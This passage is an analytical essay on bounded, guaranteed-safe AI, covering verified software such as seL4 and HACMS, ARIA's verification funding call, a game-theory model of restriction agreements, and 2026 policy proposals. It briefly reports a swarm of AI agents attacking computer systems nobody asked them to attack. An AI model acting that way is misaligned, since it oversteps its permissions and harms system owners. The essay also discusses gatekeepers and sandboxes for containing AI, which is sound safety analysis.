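The broadest domains on the list come with weaker guarantees. Ammann wants to include models of the climate, epidemics and the whole economy, where scientists disagree about what causes what. She suggests that verifiers might have to check these models for consistency instead of correctness. A model of an epidemic can be consistent with itself and with the evidence it was given and still predict the wrong number of deaths. Counting such work would raise the estimate of how much value bounded domains can capture, but only by loosening the meaning of "guaranteed".

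Strategic value is harder still to capture. Governments and companies may want AI most for intelligence work, negotiation, and research that makes AI more capable. An AI that designs better AI could do nearly all its work inside one sealed data centre, and a verifier could confirm that it stayed within its computing limit. But it would produce a new general AI, and nobody knows how to bound that AI's effects after release.

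## Could bounded systems protect critical infrastructure from other AI?

Supporters of guaranteed-safe AI argue that it has security benefits as well as economic ones. If electricity, water and communications are hard to break, a hostile or uncontrolled AI elsewhere can do less damage. Ammann expects much of the method's strategic importance to come from this protection. Her argument could hold even if bounded systems only ever do a small part of the economy's work.

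Protecting infrastructure prevents only some of the harm an AI could do. Secure pumping stations don't prevent fraud or propaganda, and stopping someone from making a pathogen takes other defences, such as DNA screening. But hospitals, banks and emergency services all need power and communications, including in a crisis that began elsewhere.

### Why software is the most favourable case

A program does only what its instructions and its processor make it do, so engineers can in principle describe everything it might do, whereas they have to measure how a pump wears or how much heat a reaction gives off. ARIA relies on this in its call for verified security software. The call uses the term "pure cyber" for attacks on running code through a network or other data connection. These attacks depend on finding an input that makes the code do something its designers never intended, so a proof that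 no such input exists would rule them out.

Heartbleed, a flaw found in 2014 in the widely used encryption library OpenSSL, shows what such a proof involves. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) traces the flaw to a missing check. One computer could test its connection to another by sending a short message and stating the message's length. The other computer sent back as many bytes as the stated length, without checking that the message was really that long. An attacker could send one byte, claim to have sent 60,000, and receive the next 59,999 bytes of the other computer's memory, which might include secret keys.

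A suitable specification is that a reply contains only bytes that the sender sent. Testing every message is impossible, since there are more than 10<sup>240</sup> messages of 100 bytes, but the proof needs only two cases. If the stated length exceeds the number of bytes received, the corrected program discards the message and sends nothing. Otherwise it copies no more bytes than it received. Every message falls into one of these cases, so the specification always holds. The proof would have failed on the original program, which did not check for the first case.

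As with a gatekeeper, an untrusted AI can find the proof and a small checker can confirm it. Such proofs give defenders an advantage that ordinary bug-hunting doesn't, because an AI that finds flaws is equally useful to attackers, and fixing the flaws it finds doesn't show that none remain. ARIA reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks, and that Claude Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

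Software proofs need a world model too. A proof about a program's source code assumes that the compiler, which translates the code into processor instructions, makes no mistakes. It also assumes that the processor behaves as its makers describe, though their description may exist only as hundreds of pages of ambiguous prose. Even a correct processor can leak secrets through how long its calculations take. Compilers and processors are still easier to model than a chemical reaction or a crowd, because people designed them.

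### What the HACMS attackers could and could not do

DARPA's HACMS programme tested verified software on several vehicles, including a small quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter with room for two pilots. DARPA assumed that attackers knew everything about the vehicle's design but had no physical access to it. It focused on remote attacks because they can hit many vehicles at once.

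In the first 16 months, researchers rebuilt the quadcopter with about 80,000 lines of what Fisher and colleagues call high-assurance code. They wrote much of it in a new programming language that rules out memory errors like Heartbleed. They proved that the quadcopter ignores any message that is malformed or lacks the right credentials, and that every valid message it receives eventually reaches the motor controller. Jamming could still stop messages from reaching the quadcopter.

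In the next phase, the researchers added seL4, a verified microkernel. A microkernel is the small core of an operating system that controls what every other program can reach. They used it to divide one of the quadcopter's computers into two partitions. One ran the verified security-critical code, and the other ran camera software on Linux, an unverified operating system.

| Stage | What the attackers had | What they achieved |
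|---|---|---|
| Before the changes | Six weeks with the vehicles, documents and source code | They took over the quadcopter in flight and crashed its operator's computer |
| After the first phase | Six weeks with the documents and source code, using wireless attacks only | They failed to break into the quadcopter |
| After the second phase | The same knowledge, plus full administrator access to the Linux partition | They destroyed the camera software but could not affect flight |
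| After the third phase | Malicious software that a maintenance worker had loaded or that came with a camera | They could not make the helicopter leave its permitted area |

The second-phase result is the most useful for infrastructure, because the attackers started inside the system. Power companies will never verify all their software, and someone will eventually break into an office computer or a weather display. HACMS showed that a verified boundary can stop such an intruder from reaching the controls, and the safety pilot noticed no difference in how the helicopter flew.

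A verified monitor that overrides any other command limited where the helicopter could fly. The monitor is close to a gatekeeper, and like the heated vessel's gatekeeper, it needs accurate readings, in this case of the helicopter's position.

A failed six-week attempt to break in doesn't prove that nobody could. The tests mainly checked whether the proofs had left out something that a skilled attacker would try, and excluded attacks on hardware. Fisher and colleagues were also reporting on a programme they had managed, and Fisher now heads ARIA.

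### The cost of seL4

According to ARIA, verifying seL4's 9,300 lines of code took about 27 person-years. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, puts the whole project at about 25 person-years, including design and new research. Fisher and colleagues count two person-years to design and write the kernel, 11 to prove it correct and nine to improve the tools. In all three accounts, most of the effort went into verification.

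The original proof also did not cover all 9,300 lines. Trustworthy Systems counts 8,700 lines in the programming language C and 600 in assembly language, which is closer to the processor's own instructions. The proof covered 7,500 of the C lines, leaving out the assembly code and the code that starts the system. The proof was about 200,000 lines long and had grown to 480,000 by the time Fisher and colleagues described it, after the team had proved further properties.

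Those person-years of work uncovered defects that testing had missed. Use of the kernel had exposed 16 defects in the C code before the last stage of the proof began in earnest. The proof then exposed another 144, many of them simple typing errors that could have crashed the kernel or let an attacker in.

Verifying 9,300 lines in 27 person-years works out to about 340 lines per person per year. At that rate, verifying the Linux kernel's roughly 40 million lines would take more than 100,000 person-years, even if the work grew no faster than the code. Fisher and colleagues cite a 2006 estimate that the world had fewer than 5,000 experts in formal methods. Together, they would need over 20 years, and the kernel would have changed long before they finished.

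Repairing a proof after a software change can also take too long for a water company that needs an urgent update. The seL4 team added one simple system call and repaired the proof in less than a week. Another change affected less than 5 per cent of the code but broke assumptions throughout the proof, and the repair took about a person-year.

### What AI has changed

A 2025 benchmark by Bursuc and colleagues, which ARIA cites, tested whether general-purpose language models could write programs from formal specifications and prove that the programs met them. It contained 12,504 specifications across three systems. The models succeeded on 82 per cent of tasks in Dafny, 44 per cent in Verus, which verifies programs written in Rust, and 27 per cent in Lean. Dafny was probably easiest because its built-in solver fills in many proof steps automatically.

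These figures are already out of date. The 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is far beyond what the 2025 models could do. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, an article making ARIA's case for the funding call, describes a newer result for practical software. In 2026 the organisation that develops Lean used general-purpose AI to rewrite zlib, a compression library found in almost every computer, and to prove that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original data. This appears to be the program in which a tester later found two bugs outside the verified code.

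The zlib result is more relevant to infrastructure than the benchmark result, because companies already rely on zlib and the AI had no special training in proofs. But zlib is only one library, and its purpose is unusually simple. Its main specification fits in a sentence. Fisher and colleagues note that nobody can state so briefly what it means for a microkernel to be correct. The specification for the seL4 microkernel took about four person-months to write and is a third as long as the C code when both are expressed in the same notation.

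If AI did all the proving for a kernel like seL4, the 11 person-years of proof work could shrink to days or weeks of computing. People would still have to decide what the kernel should do, read the specification and check that it covers the attacks they care about. That might take a few person-years for a kernel and a few days for a compression library. AI would make it practical to verify many more components, but it would save the most on those whose purpose is easy to state.

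### ARIA's £20 million test

In its call, ARIA asks how much critical software a team can now verify with AI. It favours components at trust boundaries, where data or commands pass from a less trusted system to a more trusted one. One verified component there can protect a lot of unverified software behind it. The call lists six examples, including these four.

| Component | What the team would prove | What the proof would leave out |
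|---|---|---|
| Remote login service | Nobody gets in without completing a valid login | Faults in the encryption routines or operating system |
| Controller for a private network | Each device can reach only what the access policy allows | Whether the policy is sensible and the identities are genuine |
| Output path of an AI system | Every output passes through the required checks | Whether the checks recognise harmful outputs |
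| Environment for running AI agents | An agent can use only the permissions it has received | Whether it should have received them |

The last two would help an infrastructure company contain its own AI, even if an attacker had hijacked it. They can't contain an AI that someone else is running.

Teams work in eight-week cycles. They spend six weeks building and verifying a component, an independent team attacks it for a week, and the builders spend the final week studying the results and choosing the next target. The attackers can watch the whole building stage, so they can prepare before their week begins. HACMS gave its attackers six weeks at a time, but those attackers had no AI to help them. ARIA expects most teams to have two to four people and to spend up to £200,000 per cycle on computing. Teams must publish their specifications and proofs so that outsiders can look for gaps.

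ARIA planned to fund three to six teams but chose more. In early December 2026, its programme page listed eight projects sharing £22 million. They range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. The page did not include the teams' names or any results. A team that started on 1 September, as planned, would have completed only one cycle by then. ARIA is still accepting applications from more teams.

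Successful attacks and their causes are the results to look for. Better checkers can help if attackers get in through an error in a proof, but more AI-written proofs would not stop attackers who exploit something the specification omitted.

### How much damage could verified software prevent?

ARIA estimates that a robust solution to pure cyberattacks would be worth at least £1 trillion a year worldwide. It starts from a European Commission estimate that cybercrime cost £5 trillion in 2020, and notes that the cost would reach £10 trillion by 2025 if the earlier trend continued. The 2025 figure is hard to believe because it would be more than a tenth of world output. Both figures also cover every kind of cybercrime, so they are a poor guide to the value of protecting infrastructure.

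The calculation also depends on the 30 to 40 per cent of costs that ARIA attributes to pure cyberattacks. Besides the exclusions described earlier, such as deception of staff, the call leaves out physical side channels, such as measuring a chip's power use to infer secret data. Removing all pure cyberattacks would reduce total costs by that much only if attackers didn't switch to another method.

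Suppose an attacker has ten independent ways into a plant, and four of them are flaws in software. Verification removes those four.

| Chance that each way in works | Chance of getting in by any of ten ways | Chance with six ways left |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 26% |
| 10% | 65% | 47% |
| 30% | 97% | 88% |

Removing 40 per cent of the ways into a system reduces the chance of a break-in by about a third against the weakest attacker, but by less than a tenth against the strongest. A capable AI is likely to be a strong attacker, and it can both search code for flaws and write convincing messages to staff. Verified software at the outer boundary is therefore least effective against the attackers its supporters are mainly worried about.

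Verified boundaries inside the plant can offer more protection. If the strongest attacker in the table also has to cross a boundary between the office network and the controls, with a 10 per cent chance of crossing it, the overall chance of success falls from 88 to about 9 per cent. This holds whether the attacker first got in through a software flaw or by deceiving an employee. The benefit of verified software could then be much greater than you would expect from the 30 to 40 per cent figure.

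A bounded system can protect infrastructure only if an attacker can't cross its boundary with valid permissions. In the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid, the attackers used staff logins to open breakers, and a verified control system would have carried out their commands. Limiting the commands themselves would help more, such as with a rule that nobody can open more than a few breakers a minute from a remote connection. Engineers would need to make sure the rule didn't block a real emergency response.

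### Old equipment and wrong specifications

Fisher and colleagues advise against verifying existing code, because it is easier to write a program and its proof together. But infrastructure already runs on a great deal of code that operators can rarely switch off. If utilities replaced a twentieth of their controllers each year, starting in 2028, half of the old controllers would still be in service in 2038.

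ARIA proposes putting verified components in front of old equipment. A verified gateway could sit between a substation and the outside network and pass on only a short list of permitted commands. Fisher and colleagues compare this to protecting an old building from earthquakes by rebuilding its foundations. Adding a gateway is much faster than replacing every controller, but it checks only the traffic that passes through it, so an attack through a forgotten modem or an infected maintenance laptop would bypass it.

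Someone also has to install the gateway and keep its settings correct. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity Thought Bubble*, from August 2025, reports that water systems, rural hospitals and local governments often lack the time, money and staff to improve their defences. Free verified software would remove only part of the cost. A small water company might benefit more from a supplier that installs and maintains the gateway, although the supplier's access would give attackers another way in.

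A specification can be formally correct and still allow behavior nobody wants. A compression program that left every file unchanged would meet zlib's main specification, because decompression would always return the original. Users would quickly notice that their files were not getting smaller, but a missing security requirement may stay hidden until an attacker finds it.

Official standards don't solve this problem, because they can contain flaws. The Triple Handshake attack of 2014 exploited a weakness in the design of TLS, the standard that protects most web connections. Even a program proved to follow the standard as it then stood would have been vulnerable. ARIA's outline for a verified TLS server therefore requires proof both that the design is secure and that the program follows it.

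The record of CompCert, a verified compiler, gives some idea of how much protection remains when assumptions fail. In 2011 researchers who tested C compilers with random programs reported 325 bugs. The few in CompCert came from a part that had not yet been verified and from its model of the hardware. The researchers found errors in the middle stages of every other compiler they tested, but six years of processor time exposed none in CompCert's verified middle stages. The proof also narrowed down where to look for the remaining faults.

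Verified components create a new risk if everyone uses the same one. An error in the specification of a gateway used at 1,000 substations would give an attacker the same way into all of them. This is a reason to have several teams write specifications independently and compare them. It is not a reason to avoid proofs, since unverified products can be just as widespread.

### Hardening a grid's software without putting AI in charge

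The resilience argument is strongest when AI helps to build infrastructure software but plays no part in running it. If AI finds the proof for a substation gateway, engineers can check the proof, install the gateway and disconnect the AI. The gateway will keep working even if the AI's developer goes out of business, the data centre loses power, or people later discover that the AI was untrustworthy.

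Putting an AI in control of the grid adds another system that has to keep working. The AI needs computers, sensor data, communications and updates, and an attacker can interfere with any of them. A good gatekeeper would stop a hijacked AI from breaking the grid's limits, but the operator would still need another way to run the grid whenever the AI failed. In the two-generator town example, an attacker who disabled the AI might force the operator to rely entirely on local power, at £7,500 an hour instead of £4,500.

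Staff would also get less practice at running the grid manually. After the 2015 attack in Ukraine, workers restored power by going to substations and closing breakers by hand. If an AI had been running the grid for ten years, fewer people might know how to do that. Regular drills could preserve the skill, at some cost, and operators would have to run the grid without the AI often enough to know that they still could.

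An AI controller might still make a grid more resilient by responding to failures faster than people can, but only if it prevents more failures than its extra connections and equipment cause. HACMS provides no evidence on this because it tested whether attackers could take over or disrupt a vehicle, not how well an AI could run one.

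## Would companies and states accept the restriction?

A country can harden its power grid whatever its rivals do, but keeping its most capable AI inside bounded domains is riskier, because a rival that accepts no such limit may earn more, improve its AI faster and end up dominant. Dalrymple included a small game-theory model of this problem in an appendix to his 2024 plan. He imagined rivals agreeing to use superhuman AI only inside systems with proved safety bounds, until those systems had made the world safe enough for unrestricted AI. He hoped this period would last less than 15 years and yield more than 5 per cent of unconstrained AI's potential value.

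### Dalrymple's game

Two players each choose restricted or mainstream AI. A payoff of 1 means winning the race with mainstream AI and no accident, and 0 means an accident, which Dalrymple treats as equally bad for everyone. His other assumptions are:

- Mainstream AI causes an accident with probability 50 per cent, and restricted AI with probability 0.6 per cent.
- If both players make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. A player that restricts its AI against a mainstream rival wins only 5 per cent of the time.
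- Losing to a mainstream winner leaves a player with a payoff of 0.1. Losing to a restricted winner costs almost nothing, because that winner would share the benefits.

The restricted path earns a share α₀ of the unrestricted profit for *T* years and the full profit afterwards. As a fraction of the unrestricted path, its value is

α = α₀(1 − γ<sup>*T*</sup>) + γ<sup>*T*</sup>

where γ = 1/1.0533, because Dalrymple discounts future profits by 5.33 per cent a year. In his example of a successful programme, *T* is 10 years and α₀ is 16.9 per cent, which gives α = 0.169 × 0.405 + 0.595, or about 0.66.

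If both players restrict their AI, each gets about 0.66. If neither does, half of the races end in an accident and each player averages 0.55 in the rest, so each gets about 0.28 overall. If only B restricts, A wins safely 47.5 per cent of the time and gets a share of B's success in another 5 per cent, for a total of 0.51. If only A restricts, A gets 0.08.

The table gives A's payoffs in this case and two others. Dalrymple used 30 years and 3 per cent to represent how people saw the restricted path in 2024. The middle case is invented.

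| Who restricts their AI? | 30 years, 3% of profit | 20 years, 10% | 10 years, 16.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.23 | 0.41 | 0.66 |
| Only A | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Only B | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Neither | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Type of game | Deadlock | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |

In a deadlock, both players would rather race than restrict their AI together, so they have no reason to agree to a restriction. In a prisoner's dilemma, both prefer joint restriction to a race, but each does better by racing, no matter what the other does. In a stag hunt, each player does best by matching the other, restricting if the other restricts and racing if the other races. The name comes from a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if they all take part, though any of them can catch a hare alone.

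*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* illustrates the difference with nuclear weapons. Building them is a prisoner's dilemma if they cost 1 and let the only side that has them take 2 from the other. Each side gains by building, but both end up worse off than if neither had. Using the weapons is more like a stag hunt, since neither side wants to strike unless it expects the other to.

Under Dalrymple's formulas, the game is a deadlock if α is below about 28 per cent, a prisoner's dilemma from there to about 51 per cent, and a stag hunt above that. A path that earns 5 per cent of the profit can last about 14 years and remain in the stag-hunt region, while a 15-year path would have to earn 8.6 per cent. The accessible version of the plan describes this region as requiring more than 50 per cent of the profit, but it also places a point at 13 years and 6 per cent inside the region. That point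 is consistent with the formulas, whereas the 50 per cent figure would be about right only for a permanent restriction.

In this model, duration matters much more than profit. A path that earned nothing would still produce a stag hunt if it lasted less than 13 years, and earning 20 per cent would raise that limit only to between 18 and 19 years. If the restriction is temporary, the small share of AI's value that bounded domains can capture is therefore less damaging to the plan than critics might expect. If it is permanent, α equals α₀, and the earlier rough estimate of 5 to 25 per cent would put the players in a deadlock.

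### How well do the assumptions hold?

Investors often want a return higher than 5.33 per cent. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, Dalrymple's successful case has an α of 0.49 and becomes a prisoner's dilemma. A government might therefore accept a ten-year restriction that a company's shareholders would not. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic is advertising a total market of $30 trillion while preparing to sell shares to the public. A company making that pitch would find it hard to ask investors to wait ten years for most of the money.

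The players also have to agree about the danger. Dalrymple chose the 50 per cent accident risk as a neutral starting point rather than estimating it from data. In his successful case, a player who puts the risk below about 34 per cent does better by racing even if the other player restricts its AI. One such player is enough to break the agreement, because a cautious player who expects the other to race should race too.

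Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, believes the right choices can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. But beliefs can change quickly. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons why he now wants slower progress: AI is speeding up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack.

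Even in a stag hunt with the payoffs of the successful case, A should restrict its AI only if it is at least 57 per cent sure that B will. Suppose that A has several rivals, each independently 90 per cent likely to comply, and that a single defection would do as much damage as B's. The chance that all of them comply is 59 per cent with five rivals, which is just enough, but 53 per cent with six, in which case A should race. A commenter on Mateusz's post about bounded AI similarly argues that convincing the leading companies would not be enough, because many others will soon be able to build dangerous AI.

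Inspection can partly offset this mistrust. In the 20-year case, a cheat who escapes notice gets 0.50, while one who is caught early faces an open race worth 0.28. Complying is the better choice once the chance of early detection exceeds about 37 per cent.

Dalrymple wanted rivals to check certificates from each other's AI systems. In the 2026 plan, Ammann suggests that cryptography could let a company prove a certificate is valid without revealing private details. A certificate can show that a factory's controller is bounded, but it can't show that the factory's owner has no unrestricted AI in another building.

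Inspectors would have to look inside the companies, which has started on a small scale. Anthropic has committed to giving outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, which Amodei compares to regulators sometimes placing supervisors in banks. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. These figures would help people detect a race, but people couldn't tell from them whether a company keeps its AI within permitted domains.

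Openness can put a company at a commercial disadvantage. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR, an independent evaluator, had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that they depended on hidden evidence. A rival would have to trust METR, which is easier for an American company than for the Chinese government.

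Dalrymple's players choose once and for good, whereas real companies and states can change their minds every year. If the work stays on schedule, staying in the agreement becomes more attractive because less time remains before full profits, while delays make it less attractive. If a path that earns 16.9 per cent turns out to need another 18 years, the players are in a prisoner's dilemma, no matter how long they have already kept to the agreement.

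ARIA turned to resilience in 2026 partly because it thought timely international consensus on gatekeepers had become less likely. Even before that, Dalrymple had planned only modest work with other countries, mainly workshops, research visits and shared notes. He gave priority to countries whose researchers don't need British security clearance for sensitive subjects, a group that includes the United States and Japan but not China.

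### The limits on offer in late 2026

AI companies have recently become much more willing to discuss limits, but their main proposals would limit how capable AI becomes or how fast it improves, while leaving people free to use it almost anywhere. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that developers would need suitable safeguards before each step up.

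OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested basing such limits partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before developers train it for particular tasks. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work on shared measures, but objected that loss misses much of what makes models capable, because it is measured before the later training that teaches them to write code and solve problems. He also thinks companies could easily game the measure, and that using it would push them to do more of that later training.

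A limit on capability is almost the opposite of a bounded domain. OpenAI's proposal would let a model below the limit trade shares, advise patients and write software for anyone, but would not yet allow a model above it to exist, even in a sealed laboratory. Guaranteed-safe AI would allow the more powerful model but confine it to the laboratory.

The proposals in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) also don't restrict AI's field of action. Amodei sets out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to stop AI from taking over its own development, and a slower pace overall. He considers a full pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, which is the fear that the 0.08 payoff represents. But he wants the United States to seek agreement with China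 on safety, and he welcomes White House steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents. He expects some kinds of coordination to be legally difficult without government support, even among companies in democratic countries.

Britain's plan is the broadest, but it is vague. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, published on 30 November 2026, the UK Prime Minister's Office proposes a "Manchester Compact", which Britain would promote during its G20 presidency in 2027. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. An oversight rule might keep AI out of places where people can't supervise it, but that would be a much weaker restriction than a list of permitted domains.

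Military plans point towards more autonomous action in the open world. DefenseScoop reported in December 2026 that the Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to unite its drone programmes and aims to have it operating by October 2027. A battlefield is one of the hardest places to model because the enemy tries to do things the model leaves out.

Limits on where AI may operate are nevertheless most likely to appear in arms control. The Science Diplomat reported in November that governments at a UN conference had agreed to start drafting rules for autonomous weapons, with two years to finish the text. The International Committee of the Red Cross has recommended since 2021 that such rules limit the area, duration and scale of a weapon's use. Governments have not decided whether the rules will be binding, and Russia and the United States have both resisted binding rules.

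### Restricting only some AI

Companies and states might more readily accept a narrower rule, such as one that requires bounded use only for the most capable models and lets people use older ones anywhere. If the older models brought in 60 per cent of the profit, even a permanent restriction on the newest ones would be a stag hunt in Dalrymple's game, provided the accident risk under the agreement stayed below about 16 per cent. That limit is far above the 0.6 per cent risk Dalrymple assumed for fully restricted AI, though most people would not call a 16 per cent risk of disaster safe.

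Such a rule needs a way to measure capability, which brings back the disagreement between Pachocki and Kaplan. A fixed threshold also gets harder to enforce over time. If training a model at the threshold costs $1 billion today and the cost falls by two-thirds each year, it will be about $12 million in four years, and inspectors will have many more developers to watch. Raising the threshold would keep the number of developers small, but only by exempting models that people once considered too dangerous for open use.

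The other version would apply to dangerous equipment, whichever model controls it. A regulator could require a certificate before AI operates a chemical reactor, a city's circuit breakers or a DNA synthesiser. Mateusz suggests a similar rule for high-risk uses, requiring a specification of the domain and its boundary, the safety measures, and the limits on the AI's abilities. This is the most realistic form of the restriction because regulators already license much of this equipment, and all competitors in a country would face the same rule.

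How much a country gains by acting alone depends on which equipment it regulates. A rule about breakers protects the country's own grid even if no other country adopts one, but a rule about DNA synthesisers protects the country much less, because a pathogen made abroad can cross the border. Neither rule restrains an AI that attacks over the internet or manipulates people, so countries would still need other protections against general AI.

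### When a domain works, its owner wants more

Suppose a verified AI controls the cooling in a cold-storage warehouse. After a year without trouble, the owner lets it read electricity prices so that it can cool when power is cheap. Next it sells spare capacity to the grid operator, then orders stock, and finally negotiates with suppliers. Every step makes money, and the owner can justify it by the AI's good record, although a record from a narrower domain is weak evidence about a wider one. If each extension has a 95 per cent chance of staying within what the world model covers, the chance that ten extensions all do so is only about 60 per cent.

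In Google's data centres, AI went from advising on cooling to controlling it within about two years, which shows how quickly an AI's role can grow.

Mateusz also expects owners to exploit vague limits by following the letter of a rule but not its purpose. If the permitted domain is "warehouse operations", a company's lawyers can argue that it includes negotiating with suppliers. A domain can also widen without any decision by its owner, for example when the grid operator changes what a price signal means. Mateusz leaves some research questions open, including how to move a bounded system to a new domain without losing its safety.

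A regulator could issue the certificate for a list of physical connections rather than a purpose, and have it lapse if the owner adds a connection. The gatekeeper could block any channel that isn't on the list. Adding the price feed would then require a new world model and a new proof, which might take a week for a single number with known limits. Negotiation with suppliers could not be certified, because nobody can build a world model of it. The owner could still get around the restriction by having staff read the AI's suggestions off a screen and send them to the suppliers.
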